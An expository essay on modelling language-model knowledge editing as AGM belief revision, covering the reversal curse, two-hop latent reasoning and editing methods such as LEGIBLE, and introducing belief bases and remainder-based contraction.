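# Belief Bases and Deductively Closed Belief Sets as Models of What a Language Model Knows

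## What does it mean to treat editing a language model as belief revision?

Belief revision is the branch of logic and philosophy that studies how a set of beliefs should change when its holder learns something new or gives something up. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Model editing, or knowledge editing, is a much newer branch of machine learning that studies how to change single facts in a large language model without retraining the whole model. Since about 2021, researchers have described models as having beliefs, edits as revising them, and good edits as leaving them consistent.

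AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Language models fall far short of that assumption, so it is an open question whether the theory still provides a standard for good edits, and what should replace it if not.

### What an edit is

Editing researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of a subject, a relation and an object. An edit changes the object, turning (s, r, o) into (s, r, o′). *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the subject is the United Kingdom, the relation is "the Prime Minister of", and the object changes from Boris Johnson to Keir Starmer. After the edit, the model should complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Keir Starmer". *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen,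 Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes edits that modify a fact the model already encodes from edits that inject a fact it lacks, such as another sibling for someone who has several. Belief revision theory uses different operations for these two cases.

An edit can change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or it can add the new fact to a separate memory that the model reads. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, change the weights. They treat one layer of the network as a lookup table, in which multiplying a vector k that stands for the subject by a weight matrix W gives a vector v that carries what the model has stored about that subject. To change the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, their method first computes a vector v′ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with a matrix W′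 such that W′k = v′, while disturbing the outputs for other subjects as little as possible. A system that uses a separate memory leaves the weights unchanged, stores the new fact outside them, and supplies it to the model when it is relevant to a question.

Four scores recur in the literature, under varying names. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome can illustrate the first three. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) takes this example from CounterFact, a standard dataset.

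- Efficacy, or reliability: how often the edited model gives the new object for the prompt used in the edit, "The Eiffel Tower is in".
- Paraphrase generalisation: how often it does so for a reworded prompt, such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is".
- Locality, or specificity: how often its answers on unrelated matters stay the same. The Louvre should still be in Paris.
- Accuracy on consequences, which goes under "ripple effects" or "portability": how often it is right about what follows from the new fact. If Lionel Messi leaves Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami, then he also plays in a different league.

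An edit can score well on efficacy even if the model would not write the new answer. On CounterFact, an edit passes if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", even if it would write something else. Many evaluations also use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece and checks only its prediction of each next piece. Yang, Sun and colleagues, in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested single edits in a way closer to ordinary question answering and found a success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made edits one after another and then let the model write its own answers. On one dataset, the reliability of AlphaEdit, a well-known method that changes weights, was 0.91 with teacher forcing and 0.60 without it.

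### The standard theory of belief change

AGM starts from a consequence operation, Cn. For any set A of sentences, Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of the sentences in A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists three conditions on it:

- Inclusion: A ⊆ Cn(A). Every sentence in A is among the consequences of A.
- Monotony: if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Further premises never cancel a conclusion.
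- Iteration: Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A)). Drawing consequences a second time yields nothing new.

Cn must also include whatever classical propositional logic can derive. A belief set is then a set K that contains all its own consequences, K = Cn(K), so an agent with such a set already believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

There are three ways to change a belief set. Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so that K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K÷p, removes sentences until p no longer follows (which is impossible if p is a tautology, since tautologies follow from anything). Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever has to go for the result to be consistent. An injected fact that conflicts with nothing is an expansion. Making a model forget a piece of private information would be a contraction. The ordinary edit, with a new object in place of an old one, is a revision, and AGM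 lays down six basic postulates for it:

- Closure: K∗p = Cn(K∗p). The result is again a belief set.
- Success: p ∈ K∗p. The agent believes the new sentence.
- Inclusion: K∗p ⊆ K+p. Revision adds nothing that plain expansion would not have added. (This is a different condition from the Inclusion that governs Cn.)
- Vacuity: if ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p. Where there is no conflict, revision is expansion and nothing goes.
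- Consistency: K∗p is consistent if p is consistent.
- Extensionality: if (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), then K∗p = K∗q. Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect.

The usual way to build a revision is through the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

To revise K by a new sentence p, the agent first withdraws ¬p and then adds p. The order matters because if K contains ¬p and the agent adds p first, K will contain a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic. K would then be the set of all sentences, and no later contraction could recover what the agent used to believe.

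A small example shows how much the postulates leave open. Let K be the closure of three sentences: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris; if it is in Paris, it is in France; it is not in both Paris and Rome. K then also contains "it is in France" and "it is not in Rome". To revise K by "it is in Rome" using the Levi identity, we first contract by "it is not in Rome", which means giving up either "it is in Paris" or "it is not in both". If we give up the first, "it is in France" may go too, or it may stay, since nothing in K rules out that Rome is in France. If we give up the second instead, the revised set can place the tower in both cities. All of these outcomes satisfy the six postulates.

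A much more drastic rule also satisfies all the AGM postulates. Whenever p contradicts K, the agent discards all of K and keeps only Cn({p}). The rule results from full meet contraction, a limiting case whose properties the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes as highly unrealistic. An edit that followed this rule would have perfect efficacy but would destroy locality. To exclude such results, AGM relies on a selection function that picks out the beliefs most worth keeping, and the person applying the theory has to supply it.

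### How editing research came to borrow from the theory

Early work on editing did not use logic. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) looked for new weights that would make a model prefer one answer to another for a given input while leaving its other predictions unchanged. They also wanted the model to be consistent, by which they meant that it should give the same answer when a question is reworded. For example, a model that has learned the capital of Namibia from one question should give the same answer to a paraphrase of it.

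In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) introduced the word "belief". They preferred it to "knowledge" because knowledge, on the traditional view, has to be true and justified. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can legitimately call a raccoon's informational states beliefs because doing so helps us predict its behavior. They also added a score for entailed facts, which mattered more for later work. If an edit gives a model the belief that a viper is a vertebrate, the model should also believe that a viper has a brain, and its belief about whether vipers are venomous should not change. Requiring edits to respect entailment makes the comparison with belief revision hard to avoid.

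*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) explicitly connects model editing to belief revision and draws a discouraging conclusion. Model editors want a model's outputs to stay logically consistent as it takes in new information. Belief revision has the same aim, and after decades of work philosophers still disagree about how a rational agent should pursue it. Model editors therefore face the same disagreement, whatever algorithm they use. The first version of the paper lists twelve open problems, and the abstract of the journal version mentions thirteen.

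Some of these problems are older than language models. How much a green apple supports "all ravens are black" depends on how many unobserved things one takes the world to contain, so two agents can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An evaluator who does not know the model's background beliefs therefore cannot tell a faulty inference from a reasonable one. Similarly, if an edit teaches the model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are something else. As in the Eiffel Tower case, several outcomes are admissible, and whoever writes the test has to declare one of them correct. Large changes make this harder. We might want to be able to edit a model into believing that the moon is made of cheese, if only to stress-test the method, but nobody can say what else would then be true.

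Two further problems bear directly on the AGM postulates, though the paper does not put them that way. Editing datasets contain bare pairs such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or evidence. A sensible person told this would want to know who said so, and might well not believe it. Success requires the agent to believe it anyway, and the encyclopedia entry names Success as the most controversial of the six postulates. The other problem is what Hase and colleagues call coherence at all cost. An agent with other things to do should not spend all its computation on making its beliefs coherent, and a theory in which that work is always completed leaves no room for the trade-off.

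The word "inherit" fits the rest of the list less well. One problem is about annotation, because experts will differ on how probable it is that a newly discovered vertebrate is venomous, but the benchmark still needs a label. Two others are about language models, and belief revision theorists never had to face them. One is whether a model has one set of beliefs or simulates the many people who wrote its training text. The other is the worry that a few training steps on "Beyoncé's latest album is" have no evident connection with rational revision. The paper's standard of rationality is Bayesian. Hase and colleagues prefer degrees of belief to AGM's plain yes or no, and they test edited models against an ideal Bayesian reasoner. They mention the logical omniscience of AGM agents only as a typical assumption.

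### What it is for a model to believe something

Treating editing as belief revision requires an account of when a model believes a sentence. Below, "the model believes p" means that the model consistently affirms p, or gives answers that amount to p, when the question's wording, format or surrounding text changes. Neither a single correct completion nor a high score under teacher forcing is enough.

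The prompts that test whether a model believes p are those that ask about p or call for its use, not those that argue against it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of their most basic commitments and found lines of conversation that led the models to reverse or suspend them, although some newer models held out longer. If a belief had to survive every attempt to argue against it, models would have very few beliefs, and people probably would too.

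This convention concerns behaviour and leaves open whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense, which philosophers and computer scientists dispute. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a belief is defective if it is false. If a model has only learned to continue text, the standard for its internal states is fidelity to that text, much of which is untrue. On this view, such a model does not in general have beliefs, even if its states represent the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states, and then they may well be beliefs. The paper proposes measuring a model's belief that p by asking it "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability that it assents by the probability that it either assents or dissents. Stable assertion is a similar test that uses many forms of question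 instead of one. Both go wrong for a model that lies, as the paper acknowledges of its own measure.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look beyond behaviour and require something inside the model to qualify as the belief, judged by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Others look only at behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models sixteen differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. The number ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) concludes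 more cautiously that models' choices in simple decision problems were systematic enough to predict but supported only a weak kind of belief, local to the decision at hand.

Smolin and Wilder's results give some reason to think that stable assertion is a realistic notion for the best current models, at least on yes-or-no questions like those they used. Sceptics about belief can accept the convention too, because the logic depends only on which sentences are in the set.

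### Where the theory does not fit

Let K be the set of sentences a language model believes. K cannot be a belief set, however capable the model is. By Closure, if p is in a belief set, then so is "p or q" for every sentence q in the language. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* also has in her belief set the sentence "Either Shakespeare wrote Hamlet or Charles Dickens wrote Hamlet". Closure also puts every tautology into the set, whatever the agent believes about the world. Tautologies can be arbitrarily long, but every model has a limit on the length of text it can take in, so the set would contain sentences that nobody could give the model as input, let alone get it to assert.

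The difficulty extends beyond monstrous sentences. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) reports that computing an AGM revision exactly is co-NP-complete in general, which in practice means that known methods can take time exponential in the size of the problem. A belief set also cannot keep a contradiction local. If a model stably asserts both p and ¬p, then by Closure it believes every sentence. Models do contradict themselves, but they do not then assert everything.

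Closure, the postulate that puts the idle disjunction about Dickens into K, also puts there, given the rest of what the model believes, the league in which Messi now plays. AGM does not distinguish between the two, although it arguably doesn't matter whether a model believes the disjunction, and a model would probably agree to it if asked. Closure is awkward as a test of edits because every edit to every model fails it. Since an edit either satisfies the postulate or doesn't, the test can't show whether a careful edit came closer than a botched one.

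The encyclopedia entry calls closure "clearly an unrealistic idealization", and belief revision theorists have long had two responses. Levi's was to reinterpret K as the set of sentences an agent is committed to believing, whether or not she actually believes them. The other is to drop closure and use what Sven Ove Hansson calls a belief base, a usually finite set of sentences, each held in its own right. Belief bases have begun to appear alongside knowledge editing in the literature on language models, for instance in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026), where their appeal is that they are closer to the way language expresses belief. How attractive either response is depends in part on how far models fall short of closure. If they nearly satisfied it in the cases people care about, the idealisation would be easy to accept.

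## How far are language models from drawing the consequences of what they know?

It hardly matters if a model never forms the disjunction about Shakespeare and Dickens, but it matters more if the model can state two facts and not what plainly follows from them, because a user who hears the facts will expect it to know the consequence too. The two inferences of this kind that researchers have studied most are reversing a single fact (from "A is B" to "B is A") and combining two facts that have something in common.

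### Turning a fact round

A person who learns that Alice's husband is Bob can say who Bob's wife is, but *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models often can't reverse facts they learned in training. Models trained on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey through Time", failed to name her when asked who directed it. With real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models had no trouble reversing a fact when it was stated in the prompt.

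Swapping the two names is not always a valid inference, since gelato is a dessert but not every dessert is gelato. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test in terms of an inverse relation. A model is trained on a fact A R B, the tester specifies the proper inverse relation R⁻¹, and the model passes if it can produce A when given B and R⁻¹.

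More ordinary training data does not remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point to Zipf's law, under which a few things appear in text very often and most very rarely, so even a model trained on the whole internet will have seen many facts in only one order. As a remedy, they trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact.

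By 2026 there were several remedies for the reversal curse, but the problem persisted. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a one-billion-parameter model, which then got half of the reversals right, up from almost none. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, worked with models of up to four billion parameters. They trained each model on many facts in both directions, so that it could learn that the relation was reversible, and on the rest in only one direction. With ordinary training, in which the model learns to predict the next word, scores on the held-back reversals were still near 0%. When the training also hid words for the model to fill in, scores rose, reaching 45% for the four-billion-parameter model on the fictional celebrities,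 but they fell back to 0% if the hidden words never included A.

So the models got better at reversal only when training had required them to produce A. Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the internal vectors for a fact and for its reverse and found them far apart, much as one would expect if the model had stored them as separate entries. Their tests would miss a connection that was systematic but non-linear. If they are right, an edit to "Alice's husband is Bob" may leave "Bob's wife is Alice" unchanged. In a belief set, revising by either sentence also revises by the other, provided the set contains the obvious facts about marriage.

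### Joining two facts

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge, which the question does not name. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out its steps, so it can name Lennon first and then recall his wife. If it must answer immediately, it has to rely on what researchers call latent reasoning, finding the bridge and using it within the computation that produces its first word.

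Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, which no model could have seen before. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the skill. For the other 243, it contained only the facts themselves. The models recalled those facts perfectly and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could reason in writing, but they performed at chance when they could not.

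The order in which a model stores the two facts does not seem to explain the failure. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers from bottom to top. If the fact about Hay's birthplace sits lower in the stack than the fact about Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up her birthplace. But about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, and the model should succeed on those. Balesni and colleagues also trained facts like the marriage into the lower layers and facts like the birthplace into higher ones, and the models still failed.

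An early version of the paper called these failures the two-hop curse. The later version is more guarded, because the same models did compose facts when both appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when only one was invented and the other came from the model's original training. In the last case, for example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

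When a test uses real facts, the model may have read the answer in training instead of inferring it. To reduce this risk, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). The best models then combined facts without writing out the intermediate step about 80% of the time when the link between the facts was a country, and 5% of the time when it was a year. Because the results vary this much, it makes little sense to give a single rate at which a model draws consequences.

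Differences in what models read during pretraining may explain the spread. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled everything their models read by training small ones from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models reached 97% accuracy on single facts but only about 1% on two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on new two-hop questions rose as high as 76% for those people but stayed at 1 or 2% for everyone else, whatever format the added text took. The models had learned something about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

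In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why a model can know two facts but fail to combine them. They trained an eight-layer model on abstract symbols. It could compose two facts if the second came from a group used in two-hop training examples, but not if it came from a group that had appeared only as single facts. When a model answers a one-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into a word. Training on single facts therefore never teaches the upper layers to look up a fact about an entity, which the second hop requires. Zhang and colleagues then fed the output of a set of layers back into the same layers. This brought the answer to the first hop to the layers that look facts up, and composition worked for every group.

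Larger models do better, but the gains are slow at first. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the training data a small model needs for latent reasoning grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers it needs grows linearly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (the word-pieces in which models process text). The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing gets a third of the answers right. The best models got about half right, and they lost most of that advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of other text accompanied the question. Both facts needed for the answer were in the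 prompt, so a memory that supplies an edited fact to a small model doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

### What written reasoning still adds

The largest models have moved a long way. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that by 2026 models would still be unable, without written reasoning, to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, put the question to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 128 times each, and both were right every time. On a larger set of questions designed to rule out shortcuts, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions, Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three hops Gemini 3 Pro managed 34%, and on four every model was at or near chance. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt used a workaround and allows a small chance that some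 reasoning went unseen.)

Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to each question, which added no relevant information but gave the model more tokens over which to compute. This alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46 to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34% on three-hop questions. So a model with the same weights can reach different conclusions from the same question depending on how much computation the prompt allows, even when it writes no reasoning.

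Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found a further improvement between two OpenAI models. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol could manage perhaps two or three hops, and GPT-6 Astra perhaps four or five, including hops that depend on fairly obscure facts. The test was informal. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on each model. One prompt required a model to recall the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra always got it right, and Sol did so 30% of the time. When the prompt instead identified Belgrade by referring to the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20% and Sol's to zero.

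Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suspects that it does so well because each pass gives it another chance to retrieve a fact. That would fit what Zhang and colleagues saw in their eight-layer model. OpenAI has attributed the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to the looping, but Subramani finds this hard to accept without a specific mechanism.

The benefit of written reasoning therefore depends on the model and the length of the chain. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned performed at chance without it and had good accuracy with it. Balesni and colleagues also measured a gap on real facts in the leading models of the time, and thought it might be narrowing with scale. The results for Gemini and Astra support this for short chains, but models still do much better on long chains when they write the steps down.

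### Facts that a model can state but not use

An edit makes composition harder, because it replaces one link in a chain that the model may have learned long before. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, examined such edits in three models of seven to eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B). The main test used 213 questions that each depend on two facts, of which the edit changes only the first. For example, one edit moves the origin of gelato from Italy to Portugal, and the question asks for the capital of the country where gelato originated.

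After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled the new fact 97 to 100% of the time, and they already knew 86 to 91% of the second facts. Both premises should therefore have been available for over 80% of the questions, yet the fine-tuned models answered only 30% of them without written reasoning. Even before the edit, the same models had combined their original facts along the same chains only 51 to 55% of the time. Practice questions did not help. CaKE, an editing method that also trains the model on reasoning exercises written by another language model, scored 27 to 34%.

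To find out where the chain breaks, Shi replaced one piece of the computation and left the rest alone, a technique known as patching. At each layer, a model has a vector for every token in the text, its hidden state, and the next layer computes new vectors from these. For the gelato question, patching goes like this:

1. Run the unedited model on the sentence "This is about Portugal" and record the hidden state of "Portugal" at one of the middle layers.
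2. Run the edited model on the two-hop question as far as that same layer.
3. At the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge, "the country where gelato originated", replace the hidden state with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the answer.

Shi did this with questions phrased as sentences to complete. Before the patch, fine-tuned models and those edited by comparable methods scored 0.21 to 0.28. With the patch, they scored 0.54 to 0.55 on Qwen2.5, 0.35 to 0.45 on Llama-3 and 0.45 to 0.51 on Qwen3. When Shi inserted the old entity or an unrelated one in the same place, the score never exceeded 0.20. So the models could still do the second hop once they had the right entity to start from.

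Whether the replacement works depends on the layer. Shi had first tried it at each layer, using unedited models and a separate set of questions. It worked from about layer 2 to layer 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and from layer 6 to layer 12 in Qwen3-8B, raising accuracy from between 0.03 and 0.06 to between 0.20 and 0.26. These numbers are low because Shi had not checked that the models knew the second fact, and even naming the bridge in the prompt gave only 0.22 to 0.34. At late layers the replacement did nothing because the second hop was already under way.

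After fine-tuning, the model can say the new fact, in Shi's terms, but the second hop can't read it. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the word "Portugal" at the end of a sentence, and a change near the output can be enough for that. In the middle layers, the vector at the bridge stays about as far from the model's own vector for the new entity as it was before the edit. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, where the second hop finishes using the bridge, the relative distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after it, and in more than 60% of the questions the bridge was still closer to the old entity than to the new one.

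Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the edited sentence and its paraphrases, and w is a weight, set to 3. L_read pulls the bridge towards the new entity:

L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

d is a description such as "gelato's country of origin", h(d) is the edited model's hidden state at the last token of d, and e(o) is the unedited model's hidden state for the new object o in "This is about o". Both hidden states come from the layer where the model finishes using the bridge for the second hop. To keep the edit from changing other facts, L_keep measures in the same way how far it has moved the hidden states for descriptions of three other subjects of the same relation, and holds them in place. The training data contain no two-hop questions.

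With LEGIBLE, the three models answered 0.71, 0.62 and 0.63 of the 213 questions, more than twice their scores with fine-tuning. They also scored higher than they had with their own original facts (0.54, 0.51 and 0.52). A 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 with LEGIBLE, 0.38 with fine-tuning and 0.61 with its own facts. On a benchmark by Balesni and colleagues that links invented people to real entities, LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's score from 0.17 to 0.49, compared with 0.67 when the entity was named outright.

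Shi scored generously, putting each question in two forms and counting it as correct if the right answer appeared in the output to either. This is a much weaker test than stable assertion. Under a stricter rule, which also rejects any output that names the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 0.50, 0.45 and 0.53 on the three models. The models' own facts scored 0.30 to 0.37 and fine-tuning 0.11 to 0.21, so the ranking is unchanged, but LEGIBLE still misses at least half of the consequences on two of the models. The edits also disturbed many neighbouring facts, though fewer than fine-tuning did.

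LEGIBLE copies the model's existing vector for the bridge, so it works only if the model already knows the bridge, as it does Portugal. It therefore cannot fix the original form of the two-hop curse, which involves two new facts about an invented person, such as Hay, the wife of Russ. But the diagnosis may also apply to facts that were not edited in. Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite true facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, then tested questions for which the model could answer both hops separately. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.89, although the rewriting added no new facts. Each fact has to be rewritten individually, since rewriting 120 facts of one relation did not help with that relation's other facts.

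### Missing, unwritten and overridden consequences

A score on two-hop questions combines very different kinds of failure. Sometimes the model never computes the consequence, even when it is allowed to reason in writing. This is probably true of many reversals. If the model does not retrieve the name Daphne Barrington when given the title "A Journey through Time", it has no premise to write down.

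In other cases the model can work out the consequence, but only in writing. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could work out that Russ's wife was born in Showing if they first wrote that his wife was Hay. They asserted this when the prompt let them reason but not when it demanded an immediate answer, so a list of a model's beliefs is incomplete unless it states how much writing and computation the prompt allowed. In such cases the editor has no stored facts to fix, and letting the model reason in writing may be enough.

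An older answer can also override the new consequence. After an edit changed gelato's origin to Portugal, Qwen2.5-7B still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. Shi's measurements suggest that the second hop had started from Italy. Another possibility with facts of this sort is that the training data stated the two-hop answer outright and the model stored it separately, so editing the first fact doesn't change it. Either way, this is worse than failing to draw the consequence, because a model's beliefs cannot all be true if it gives Portugal as gelato's origin, Lisbon as the capital of Portugal, and Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated.

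An evaluator can tell these cases apart by asking the question twice, with and without written reasoning, and comparing each wrong answer with the one the model gave before the edit. In 25 to 56% of their errors on Shi's questions, models edited by fine-tuning or CaKE gave the bridge itself rather than the old answer or a random one. Asked for the official language of Yulia Lipnitskaya's country after an edit that made her a citizen of Latvia, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia", the bridge, while the model edited by CaKE answered "Russian", the old answer.

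### Why an ideal reasoner would not satisfy closure either

Despite all these failures, a defender of closure can reply that models ought to do better, and that closure may describe only what they are committed to, as Levi held. If belief comes in degrees, a different objection applies even to an agent with unlimited time and perfect logic.

The measure of belief that Hofweber and colleagues propose gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1. To get from such numbers to a plain list of beliefs, the natural rule is to pick a threshold, say 0.9, and to count a sentence as believed if its probability is at least that high. Now take twenty independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95. The agent believes every one of them. The probability that all twenty are true is

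0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the agent does not believe their conjunction, and shouldn't. Closure demands that it does, since the conjunction follows from the twenty claims taken together. Nor does everything hang on independence. If the claims depend on one another, the probability of the conjunction can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.95, and nothing guarantees that it reaches the threshold.

With forty-five such claims, the agent's beliefs also become inconsistent. The probability that at least one claim is false is then just over 0.9, so the agent believes each claim and also believes that they are not all true. Closing these beliefs under consequence would therefore yield the set of all sentences. Makinson, the M in AGM, described this problem in 1965 using the example of a writer who stands by every sentence of a book but apologises in the preface for the errors it must contain. Raising the threshold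 to 1 restores closure, but the agent then believes only what it is certain of, which for a language model is almost nothing.

The argument justifies only some failures to draw consequences. If p implies q, then q is at least as probable as p, so any consequence of a single belief also passes the threshold. An ideal reasoner who believes that Alice's husband is Bob will always believe that Bob's wife is Alice. Two premises at 0.95 each have a joint probability of at least 0.90, even if they are not independent, so their consequences also pass a threshold of 0.90. Uncertainty therefore doesn't justify the reversal curse, or missing a two-hop answer when the model is that confident of both facts. It does justify refusing to endorse a long conjunction, or the conclusion of a long chain of inferences in which every link is slightly uncertain.

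## What is a belief base, and how is it revised?

In 1985, the year of the AGM paper, Makinson remarked that in real life people contract a smaller base of sentences, never the whole deductively closed set that follows from it. Fermé and Hansson quote this remark when they introduce belief bases in *Belief Change* (2018).

An agent with a belief base A believes p if p follows from A (p ∈ Cn(A)), even if A does not contain p. The members of A are her basic beliefs. Her other beliefs are derived, and she loses a derived belief when her basic beliefs no longer imply it.

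Fermé and Hansson give the example of Susan, who believes that the moon goes round the earth and that her copy of *Don Quixote* is on her bedside table. These beliefs imply that the moon goes round the earth if and only if the book is on the table, so she believes that too. Then she sees that the book isn't there. She can't keep both her belief about the moon and the biconditional, and since both are in her belief set, under AGM she has to choose between them. If her base contains only the two original beliefs, she doesn't have to choose, because the biconditional was merely derived and is lost when she gives up her belief about the book.

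Hansson's theory uses the same consequence operation as AGM, so Susan still believes everything that follows from her base, including many things she will never think of. Belief bases alone therefore don't describe a model that can state two facts and miss their consequence. They do explain what happens to derived beliefs when a premise changes, as it does when a model is edited.

### Same beliefs, different bases

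The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two people, Abe and Bob, who agree on everything and then learn the same thing. Let p be the sentence that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and q the sentence that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's belief base is {p, q}, and Bob's is {p, p↔q}. The two bases have exactly the same consequences, so Abe and Bob would give the same answer to any question about the party or Ms Smith.

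Both now learn that the party will not support the subsidy. They give up p and add ¬p:

- Abe's base becomes {¬p, q}, so he still believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy.
- Bob's base becomes {¬p, p↔q}, so he now believes that she won't.

The original bases are statically equivalent, because they represent the same beliefs, but not dynamically equivalent, because the same revision changes them differently. Neither man had to choose which beliefs to give up, since removing p was enough to make the rest of his base consistent with ¬p. AGM can reproduce both outcomes only by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions for the same belief set. So even a complete list of a language model's beliefs would not determine which consequences an edit to the model should have.

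What remains after a withdrawal also depends on how finely the base divides its information into separate sentences. The bases {p, q} and {p∧q} have the same consequences, but an agent who withdraws p keeps q in the first case and is left with nothing in the second.

Some theorists regard this as a defect. Fermé and Hansson report that Mukesh Dalal treated a base as merely a convenient way of writing down a belief set, and required changes to respect the irrelevance of syntax: if Cn(A) = Cn(B), then Cn(A÷p) = Cn(B÷p). Abe and Bob violate that principle. Fermé and Hansson reply that {p, q} and {p∧q} are different states of belief. The reply is convincing if the base records something about the agent, such as which things she learned separately. It is much less convincing if somebody else wrote the base without any such evidence, because the outcome of a revision then depends on how the writer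 happened to divide the content into sentences.

### Contraction with remainders

To contract a base A by p, the agent needs a subset of A that does not imply p, and it should be as large as possible. A remainder is a set X such that:

- X ⊆ A;
- p ∉ Cn(X);
- if X ⊂ Y ⊆ A, then p ∈ Cn(Y).

The last condition makes X maximal: if the agent put back anything else from A, p would follow again. A⊥p stands for the set of all remainders. A selection function γ picks out the best of them, at least one if there are any. If there are none, which happens only when p is a tautology, the agent leaves the base as it is. The result of the contraction is what the selected remainders have in common:

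A÷p = ⋂γ(A⊥p)

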